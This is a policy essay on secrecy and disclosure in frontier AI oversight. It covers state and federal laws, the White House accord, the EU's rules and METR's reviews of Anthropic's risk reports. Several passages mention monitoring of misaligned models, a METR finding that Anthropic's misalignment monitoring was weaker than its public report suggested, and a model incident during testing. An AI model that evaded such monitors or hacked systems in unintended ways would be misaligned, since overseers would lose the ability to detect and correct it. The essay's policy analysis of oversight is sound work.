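One can support disclosure and still oppose slowing AI down, because a company can publish its test results without pausing its work. People often confuse the two arguments. Kokotajlo wants both more transparency and less computing power for automating AI research, and senators at the September hearing disagreed over whether a slowdown would give China the lead.

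The US government sees some value in warning its main rival about AI incidents. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would propose a system for sharing such warnings with China. The proposal supports sharing some warnings with China but not necessarily publishing them, since the system could use private government channels.

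Kokotajlo concedes that his proposals would let some bad actors learn things sooner. To reduce the danger, he and Ball would have developers disclose that a model had reached a major new capability, but not how. A federal institute could make the announcement without naming the company. This does not help when the fact itself is dangerous, as Enrico Fermi's graphite measurements were in 1940. Disclosure rules need to allow redaction in such cases, as SB 53 already does.

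### Weapons secrets and democratic accountability

Supporters of secrecy can ask why AI should require more disclosure than nuclear weapons do. Democracies have long kept weapon designs secret while still holding elections and overseeing their armed forces. Voters know the country has bombers without seeing the blueprints, and members of Congress can examine a secret program on their behalf.

People can argue about whether to build or use a bomber without seeing its design, but Kokotajlo fears that secrecy about AI would keep the public from knowing that the most powerful AI existed.

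AI mistakes may also be harder to see than a bomber crash, because a model's wrong answer to an intelligence analyst may leave no trace outside the office. Guariglia (2026), in a statement for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says that government secrecy already keeps the public and lawmakers from learning when generative AI models make mistakes. He also says the Pentagon is deploying AI without the rigorous testing done under previous administrations.

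The comparison with weapons is still somewhat persuasive. It suggests that the public does not need every detail, as long as someone independent of the project gets the details and can act on them. Kokotajlo worries that the people running the project would decide what that person hears.

### What the defenders would keep secret

None of the main proposals would publish model weights. They differ on how much else to release, and to whom.

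| Proposal | What outsiders would learn | What would stay restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and Kokotajlo in Time, 2024 | The public: major new capabilities, the goals companies train models to follow, and redacted safety cases | How the developer achieved a capability, and sensitive intellectual property |
| Kokotajlo for the AI Futures Project, 2025 | The public: the best internal test scores and safety cases. At least 10,000 outside researchers: monitored use of internal models | Model weights |
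| Delaney in AI Frontiers, 2025 | The government: the most capable internal models, how companies use them, and security plans | The models, which companies would guard against rivals, hackers and foreign states |
| AI 2040, as Planned Obsolescence describes it, 2026 | The public: nearly all AI research, including training code | Model weights, customer data and a little other sensitive information |

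Delaney is closest to the people who put secrecy first. He wants mandatory disclosure mainly so that officials can see what companies are building, and he thinks security clearances might be appropriate for key staff. He also presents oversight as a way to protect the industry. He writes that regulations became so strict after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl that construction of new American nuclear plants stalled until 2013, and that an AI disaster could cause a similar backlash.

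AI 2040, at the other extreme, is a plan the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, force more transparency from AI companies and spread power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It would make public the training methods that Aschenbrenner most wants to guard, but as part of a deal in which the United States and China jointly regulate AI development. The METR evaluator likes the idea but admits that the United States would have to give up "a huge chunk" of its lead, and expects a more limited system of outside audits instead. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require companies to publish their training methods, so people can defend both laws without supporting anything as radical as AI 2040.

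## Proposals for confidential oversight that serves both aims

Supporters of confidential oversight think the conflict between secrecy and disclosure is mostly about who receives information. Voters need to know whether a model is dangerous and who decided to release it. People who check the company's claims need the test results and sometimes the training methods, but hardly anyone outside the company needs the model's weights.

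The design that follows from this gives the public the safety conclusions, cleared reviewers the details, and employees a legally protected route to those reviewers. For the hypothetical model that can break into an operating system used by hospitals, the reviewers would examine the flaws it found and the company's tests. They would then report publicly that the model had crossed the company's threshold for dangerous hacking, and whether its safeguards were adequate. An engineer who thought the company had hidden a worse result could show it to the reviewers without risking her job. A rival state would learn that the model exists, but not how to build it or which flaws it found.

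In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic says that it wants to be publicly accountable, but that some of its safety information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. It therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

The design fails when the conclusion is dangerous to publish. The public also has to trust reviewers whose evidence it cannot see. That trust depends heavily on who appoints the reviewers, what evidence they can demand, and whether anyone has to act on their findings.

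### Oversight inside a government AI project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) makes the most detailed proposal, for the scenario in which secrecy would probably be strictest: the US government has taken direct control of AGI development. The paper proposes ways to make this less dangerous, but takes no position on whether the government should take control.

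Technical staff would report on a fixed schedule, such as every quarter, and also whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set amount or a model showed a capability on a list drawn up in advance. The reports would go to the project's board, named officials in the executive branch, an internal audit team and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that has carried urgent intelligence to the president since 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one.

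The board would be the main check on the project's leaders. Congress would give it legal authority to approve or forbid training larger models and using them for particular kinds of research. Its members would be civilians who understand catastrophic AI risks. Before each major step, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, and the project could proceed only if a supermajority of the board agreed. The Manhattan Project had a much weaker check. Four physicists advised the nuclear policy committee, but they were not full members and their recommendations were not binding.

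Any worried employee could trigger a short halt to a training run, and longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. For less urgent disputes, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel like the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews a technical disagreement. A surrogate could argue the case to keep the employee anonymous, and the employee could appeal.

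Whistleblower statutes may not protect people who use this channel. The federal Office of Special Counsel calls their coverage of dissent channels "untested". Government contractors are already protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger", but that is hard to demonstrate when experts disagree about how likely the danger is. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests considering a broader rule that protects people who reasonably believe that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. SB 53's rule on dangers instead requires reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial.

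The public would learn the least. A special inspector general with technical staff could audit the project, and the paper points to a possible model for publishing the results. The Secretary of Defense must send Congress the findings of the department's inspector general twice a year, and the public can read them within 60 days, except for material that could threaten national security.

Hastings-Woodhouse wrote shortly before SB 53 became law and does not discuss duties under state law. A federal project could avoid many of them anyway through SB 53's exceptions for lawful federal activity and conflicting federal contracts.

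### Auditors under the White House accord

Private companies still run the projects, and six of them have promised outside audits. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

The accord, signed on September 29, 2026, describes four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

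1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it hacks systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

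The companies later agreed to each form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. But the pledges are still voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

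The auditors' reports therefore go to the company's own directors. None of the four layers involves publishing a summary or sending the findings to a government agency. A financial auditor, by contrast, signs an opinion that shareholders can read. The accord has no equivalent, so it provides the reviewers that the confidential design calls for but not the public conclusions.

A voluntary promise gives employees no new legal protection, but SB 53 may incidentally protect some of them. The law covers reports to colleagues with authority to investigate a problem, and the new internal teams should fit that description. It does not extend to reports made to a private outside auditor. The same gap left Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR unprotected.

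The accord does not displace state law because it creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

### Four drafts of a federal law

Members of Congress want to put officials in charge instead. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer. None of the three is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

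A fourth text came from a company, Anthropic, which had been circulating the confidential bill in Congress before Politico published it on October 16. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

| Proposal | Who would examine models | What the government could do | State law |
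|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations under a Commerce Department regulator | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | Evaluations under a Commerce Department regulator | Refuse to approve an advanced model's release | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow | Stronger state laws survive |
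| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who need no license | Block a model after showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some state laws |

The SAFE AI Act would probably let reviewers see the most of what happens inside a company. An evaluator who works in the building can notice a problem that nobody thought to ask about, whereas METR had to write its questions in advance for its study of four AI companies. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, which would give companies a financial reason to listen to evaluators. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

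Schiff's bill gives the regulator more leverage over a reluctant company, because a developer that withheld evidence could lose permission to release the model. But approval before release would come too late to prevent an accident like the Hugging Face attack, which happened while OpenAI was still testing.

Under the three congressional proposals, the public would still get at least some of the information it gets now. If stronger state laws survive, California and New York would still require developers to publish safety plans and transparency reports. A court might have to decide whether a state duty to publish is "stronger" than a federal duty to show officials much more in private.

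Federal evaluators would also partly close the gap in employee protection. They would plausibly count as a federal authority under SB 53, in which case an employer could not lawfully fire a safety researcher for warning them about a catastrophic danger. Warnings to private evaluators would stay unprotected unless the new law named those evaluators as recipients.

Anthropic's draft is the hardest to judge. Mowshowitz (2026), in the widely read AI newsletter post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls it a variation on the FRONTIER Act that is stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He thinks it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law. Anthropic said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. A broad override could remove both SB 53's public documents and its protection for employees. That would leave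 the evaluators, who can stop a model only through a court.

### How the European Union divides the information

European Union law already includes parts of the confidential design. The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A company that sells the same technology to both the military and the public must still follow the act for its public sales. SB 53's exception for federal contracts is looser, since it does not require a national security purpose.

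In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, which must protect trade secrets and public security when it handles the reports. The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights. In California, developers have to report such a theft only if someone is hurt.

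The AI Office also runs an encrypted channel through which people can report violations anonymously. The EU's *Whistleblower Directive* (2019) protects contractors as well as employees, including those who go public when the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. None of the American whistleblowing laws and bills discussed earlier goes that far. However, the directive doesn't change national rules on classified information, and it covers reports of breaches of the law, so a warning about a danger that breaks no law may not qualify. An engineer in San Francisco can write to the AI Office, but she cannot count on European employment law to protect her if her employer finds out.

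### What METR saw in Anthropic's unpublished report

The best test so far of a public verdict on confidential evidence took place without government involvement. In August 2026, Anthropic published a redacted risk report and gave METR the internal version. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend.

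Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After reading examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

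Someone who had read only the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, and METR could correct that without publishing any examples. This is strong evidence that a confidential reviewer can add something that redacted documents cannot. But readers learned only the direction of the error, not whether the monitors had missed a few odd cases or a whole class of misbehavior. Outside scientists also could not check whether METR had interpreted the examples well.

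Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's review. But if Anthropic had used the veto, the public might never have known about the finding on monitoring.

The terms have since improved. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in mid-October Anthropic began giving six METR staff roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, along with office space and company hardware, and that it has no veto over the publication of their risk analyses. Anthropic can still redact non-public information, but METR can tell readers that it did so and whether the missing material mattered.

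METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. Anthropic let METR share its broadest conclusions but redacted most of the evidence behind them, saying it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

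People who put secrecy first would give the same reason. METR's earlier study of four companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. The difference probably comes from the subject. METR could hardly explain why Anthropic's research is accelerating without describing what Anthropic most wants to hide from competitors. If so, the public will get the least evidence about self-improving AI, which may be the development it most needs to understand.

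Even a heavily redacted review can expose a misleading summary. Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the private version called it plausible that the company had exceeded a factor of 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

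It is debatable whether the difference between "not yet" and "plausibly" is large enough to violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements, but only someone who had read both versions could raise the question.

### Reviewers who depend on the people they review

Critics of this approach expect the reviewers to become too friendly with the company, or the company to ignore the reviewers. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic wishes. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. By comparison, an accountant would generally have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

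The November assessment gives this objection some support. According to Bot Mutiny, one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR took no payment, but a reviewer can depend just as much on access, and METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions.

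METR's published findings count against the idea that Anthropic has already captured it, because a captured reviewer would be unlikely to call a report far from adequate or to suggest that a company had missed its own warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had likewise agreed with an earlier Anthropic report that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to show it. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version, so criticism seems to have some effect. Still, METR can only try to persuade Anthropic. If Anthropic had disagreed about the threshold and carried on, METR could have published another critical review, and the company could have ended the arrangement.

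A company could not throw out government reviewers, but they would answer to an administration that may want the same secrets kept. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, one of the models for Hastings-Woodhouse's board, shows that access alone can achieve little. The Department of Energy has to let the Board's experts into nuclear weapons facilities and respond to their recommendations, but it does not have to accept them. For this reason, Hastings-Woodhouse would make the AI board's decisions binding. Inspectors general, who cannot make binding decisions, have a mixed record.

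Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody yet has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so auditors have no agreed standard to apply. A verdict of "adequate" therefore reflects the auditor's judgment on an open scientific question. If auditors publish their evidence, other scientists can form their own view and companies can learn from one another's safety methods. Outsiders can also see which auditors are competent and which are too friendly to the companies they audit.

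This objection is harder to answer than the one about friendships, because replacing METR with stricter reviewers would not help. Cotra accepts that companies will redact intellectual property and that perfect openness is impossible. Her position supports narrower secrecy, in which reviewers publish their methods and as much evidence as they safely can. METR's November report did some of this by including a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

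Lawmakers could also reduce this dependence. New York already charges large developers for its oversight office, and a similar fee could pay for reviewers whom the companies do not choose. A law could guarantee those reviewers access for a fixed term, protect employees who bring them warnings, and let them announce that a company had rejected their advice even when they could not explain the advice.

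Classification could defeat that last safeguard. METR can at least tell the public that Anthropic removed most of its best evidence. If officials classified a reviewer's finding and their decision to overrule it, the reviewer could commit a crime by disclosing either.

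## Whether disclosure helps rival states, and what Washington withheld in 2026

Officials have a good reason to classify a reviewer's finding if a rival state could use it. A finding's usefulness to a rival depends mostly on whether it explains how to do something and whether the rival could learn the same thing another way. Spy agencies do not publish how foreign analysts assess American safety plans, so outsiders have to infer how useful each kind of document would be to a rival.

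### What a rival could learn from the published documents

A Chinese company that copied OpenAI's safety plan, with its four categories of danger and three risk tiers, would run a more careful laboratory but would not get better models, because the plan does not explain how to train them. At most, a rival might get a hint of what a developer expects to build. If the developer suddenly added safeguards for models that can design new viruses, an analyst might infer that it expected to have such a model soon.

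Test results can be more useful to a rival. A single measurement can keep it from choosing the wrong approach. Enrico Fermi's unpublished graphite measurements, for example, might have kept Germany from choosing heavy water had it seen them. But a developer only has to publish its summary of test results when it deploys the model. By then, a rival can usually open an account, test the model itself, and train its own model on the answers, so the summary adds little. The full questions and answers from a biological weapons test could be dangerous, but the state laws let the developer keep those private.

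This argument for disclosure is weaker for limited releases. When only selected companies can use a model, as with Claude Mythos Preview, China can't easily test it, and the developer's report may be the best evidence of what the model can do. Publishing the results then carries a real risk of helping China, which a delay of a few months would reduce.

Security is probably the most sensitive subject in a published plan. Large developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft. If a developer disclosed that two employees must approve any copy of the weights, it would reassure the public, but a spy would also learn how many people to recruit. A network diagram would help a spy far more, but the laws do not require one, and developers can redact details that would weaken their cybersecurity.

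Even a general description of a company's security can help a thief choose a target. Google DeepMind publicly rated its own security at level 0, which let Leopold Aschenbrenner use the rating against the company. Chinese intelligence could read it too, although a competent service would probably learn more by probing the company's network.

### What a rival could learn from an incident report

Incident reports go to state officials in confidence, so a rival state would have to steal one or find someone to leak it. Developers have to give only a short statement of what happened. A rival that obtained a report might learn about a weakness the developer had not yet repaired. If the rival had stolen a model's weights, it would also learn that the developer had noticed. Reports of stolen weights should be rare, because developers have to report such a theft only if someone gets hurt.

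Companies have voluntarily published much more than this. OpenAI's 37-page report on the Hugging Face attack explained why the company's safeguards had failed and how it planned to isolate future tests, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit suing over federal secrecy. METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 agent transcripts. A Chinese developer could use both reports to avoid the same accident. An attacker could use them to look for companies that had not yet made the same repairs, but those companies could also use the reports to fix their systems.

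### What the state laws never ask for

Research methods and model weights would help a rival most. California and New York do not require developers to publish either one or send it to a state office. Weights are more useful in the short run, because a thief gets a finished model and can try to remove its safeguards.

The state laws also let developers keep their test questions and raw results private. Outside testers already follow a similar practice. In notes on the June White House order on AI security, James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, writes that evaluators often keep their questions secret but routinely publish their results and methods, even for tests of hacking ability.

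Federal agencies may end up holding more information that a rival state would want than California does. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. It adds that companies in the federal review might face probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. California's SB 53 does not require developers to disclose a model's architecture.

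### The June 2 order

The federal government's secrecy in 2026 began with Anthropic's model Mythos Preview. That spring the White House opposed the company's plan to share the model with another 70 organizations, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Officials cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing Mythos users and the government.

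Until then the administration had mostly resisted AI safety rules. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on May 4 that officials were considering a plan for the Pentagon to test any model that federal, state or local governments use. A day later the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

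President Trump signed the order on June 2, giving agencies 60 days to create the classified tests of models' cyber abilities and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Under the order, agencies share these assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but there is no provision for sharing them with the public.

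The voluntary framework for early government access would also let developers ask whether a model under development qualifies and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get it next. The order states that it does not authorize a licensing requirement.

An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days of early access, not 30. Michelle Nie, another of the think tank's researchers, writes in the notes on the White House order that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, persuaded Trump to withdraw that draft by warning that burdensome rules would slow the US in its race with China. If so, fear of losing the lead to China shortened the government's review as well as making it more secret.

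Sanders calls the classified benchmark "unusual". He writes that it gives officials more leeway to decide which models to cover but requires the public to trust them much more. He also points out that the review covers hacking but not biological risks, and only models that a company plans to release outside the company. A developer could avoid the review by keeping its best model for its own staff, who may be doing the work that most worries people on both sides of the debate.

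### CAISI stops publishing

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's account. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who gave the instruction, amid growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by then. It would keep testing models and working with other agencies, but apparently without publishing its findings.

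*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes the account to unnamed sources in one newspaper. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Later reporting supports the account, though. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, said the unit had stopped publishing its research. By then, the pause had lasted three months past the order's 60-day deadlines.

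### A framework that only companies could read

The government began controlling who could use new models before the framework was in place. On June 12, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export control directive. Anthropic suspended worldwide access to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Protect Democracy says the bureau had never used this power to control access to an AI model. Until the bureau lifted the controls on June 30, only "trusted partners" that the government chose but did not name could use Mythos 5. In late June, OpenAI agreed to limit its new models to partners the government had vetted.

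Google then gave the government early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber, according to *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The review was officially voluntary, but every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic in June.

On August 3 the administration confirmed that it had completed the framework by the deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Staff from those companies, Meta, Nvidia and others went to the White House the next day to go over the finished framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that the administration would show the details only to companies that took part.

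An official had acknowledged that the framework was not classified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Protect Democracy.

Some of the contents leaked anyway. The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. But it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art", according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). It also does not cover open models once their developers have released them, so it does little about Chinese models that anyone can download. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for those models.

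According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the public and much of the industry still did not know which models the framework included, what the thresholds were, or who the trusted partners were.

### Protect Democracy's request for the records

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four federal agencies for the framework's text, the legal authority for it, and records of who was participating and on what terms. It asked for similar records on GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the government had launched in July to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or the thresholds.

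The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on September 1. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argued that a slow reply would be nearly as bad as none, because new models were already going through the secret review. It also listed people who had to make decisions without seeing the rules, including investors, independent evaluators and California legislators who were about to vote on AI standards.

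By mid-September the government had released 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the writer Gary Marcus (2026) qualified the headline: "Very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four groups of records: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programs.

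The government's main answer came on October 30. The Information reported that it was a refusal, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which examined the letter and its index of withheld records, reports that the government found 30 records totaling 60 pages. The government withheld all of them in full, claiming it could not reasonably separate out any part for release.

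| Withheld record | Pages | Exemptions claimed | What the exemptions cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 | National security; information that another law protects; internal advice and deliberation |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | 5 | Internal advice and deliberation |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 | National security; information that another law protects; confidential business information |

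In the letter, officials claimed that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". For Exemption 3, they relied on a 2015 law about sharing cybersecurity information. They said they withheld the partners' names because the names came from confidential customer lists, which companies had submitted for national security purposes. The index lists no GOLD EAGLE terms. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions.

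The national security claim is hard to reconcile with the White House official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified, because Exemption 1 protects only properly classified records. Someone may have classified the framework later, or the official may have spoken loosely. The government may also be right about some passages and wrong to withhold all seven pages. For example, it is difficult to see how confirming that the framework covers only closed models would help China.

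The first message in the index that names trusted partners is dated June 25, five weeks before the framework. Officials were therefore deciding who could use a model before they had finished the rules for choosing users.

### The government's reasons

The administration has explained its secrecy only briefly. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the June order, lists the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protecting critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. The order itself adds protecting American ingenuity from theft by adversaries. One can reconstruct a serious case for secrecy from these aims and the withheld records.

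Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications without human help. A detailed public report on a model like that could show which kinds of system it breaks into most easily. A foreign military could start planning attacks immediately, while hospitals might take years to fix their software. Spies would also learn from the report which company's weights to steal. Officials had just seen one model find thousands of serious flaws, so they had good reason to pause before CAISI published anything more about such models.

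A benchmark from the NSA needs even more protection. The agency breaks into foreign computers, and its test questions could reveal what it does and doesn't know. If developers knew the threshold, they could also adjust a model to score just below it and escape review.

Even the names of trusted partners could help an attacker. Each partner has access to a powerful unreleased model, so a thief could try to reach the model through the least careful one. An attacker could also use the list to choose targets, because a bank missing from it is easier to attack than one that has used the model to repair its software.

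Finally, the framework works only if companies choose to take part. They may share unreleased models, customer lists and answers to sensitive questions because they expect officials to keep them confidential. If a public records request could expose that material, companies might tell the government less, and officials would then not learn about the next dangerous model until the public did.

These reasons justify keeping the benchmark and unrepaired flaws secret, and probably some partners' names. They give much weaker support for hiding the procedure a developer follows to request a review, and almost none for hiding which law lets the government run one. The government cited only the protection of internal advice, not national security, to withhold the record that it says covers its legal authority.

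### Objections from Senator Budd and a left-right coalition

Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, objected to the reported halt in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. He shares the administration's aim of keeping the American lead in AI and argued that CAISI's publications served that aim. CAISI had published security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek so American businesses could avoid them. Open results also help outside researchers build better tests.

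This is a strong argument because the publications Budd had in mind were about Chinese models. A report on DeepSeek doesn't give China any American methods or model weights to copy. DeepSeek might learn from it which flaws to fix, and an intelligence agency might prefer that those flaws remain, but American users of the model are safer if DeepSeek fixes them.

Budd conceded that adversaries could steal technology or feed malicious instructions and data to American models, and he supported a role for the NSA. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which would let officials withhold a dangerous result without stopping CAISI from publishing others.

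In August a group of senators warned in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) that buyers may choose a Chinese model if they fear that a "black-box" government process could suddenly cut off an American one. Anthropic's customers had already lost two models at 90 minutes' notice. Secrecy meant to protect the national lead could therefore shrink it, though the letter doesn't prove that any buyer switched.

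The broadest protest came on September 9, when 28 organizations asked Trump to publish the framework. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group, which included conservative-leaning organizations such as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, as well as the consumer group Public Citizen. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), the signatories praised the aim of safe innovation but insisted that the rules for reviewing frontier models be public.

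They also argued that secrecy could entrench the most powerful companies. A small developer can't prepare for a review whose rules only its largest competitors have read. Gold reported that the administration had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from its talks. In the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, Aya Ibrahim argues that the public can't see which firms are helping to shape the framework or judge whether its tests are any good.

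Allied governments had a similar problem, because they couldn't know how to apply as trusted partners without reading the rules. According to Axios, it was unclear in August whether any of them would qualify. Vivek Chilukuri, another commentator on the White House order, notes that Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence closely with the United States, received access to Mythos only around the time of the June order.

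### Secrecy beyond technical detail

The June order classified a testing method. By the end of October the government was also withholding an evaluation unit's findings, a seven-page set of rules, the names of organizations with early access, and the record that it says covers its legal authority. None of this explains how to build or steal a model. A secrecy policy that starts from a real technical danger can therefore grow to cover ordinary government decisions within months, even if the government never officially decides to treat all AI information as secret.

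The reason for this growth is uncertain. Cautious officials may have withheld everything because sorting the safe parts from the dangerous ones takes time and expertise. They may also have wanted to keep the companies' trust, or to avoid a fight over whether the president has the power to run such a review without Congress. The withheld documents might show the reason, but only the government and some AI companies have read them.

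Outsiders also can't tell whether the secrecy worked. The public would see nothing happen whether CAISI's silence had kept China from stealing a model or planning an attack, or China had never needed CAISI's reports. The administration has not pointed to a CAISI publication that helped a rival, although it might have to keep such a case secret too.

The testers have become less independent of the officials who control publication. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the unit. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI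 safety* (2026) reported that the administration had recently asked officials at the unit to report informally to a White House office. If those officials softened a finding about a favored company, the public would have no CAISI report to compare with the company's account.

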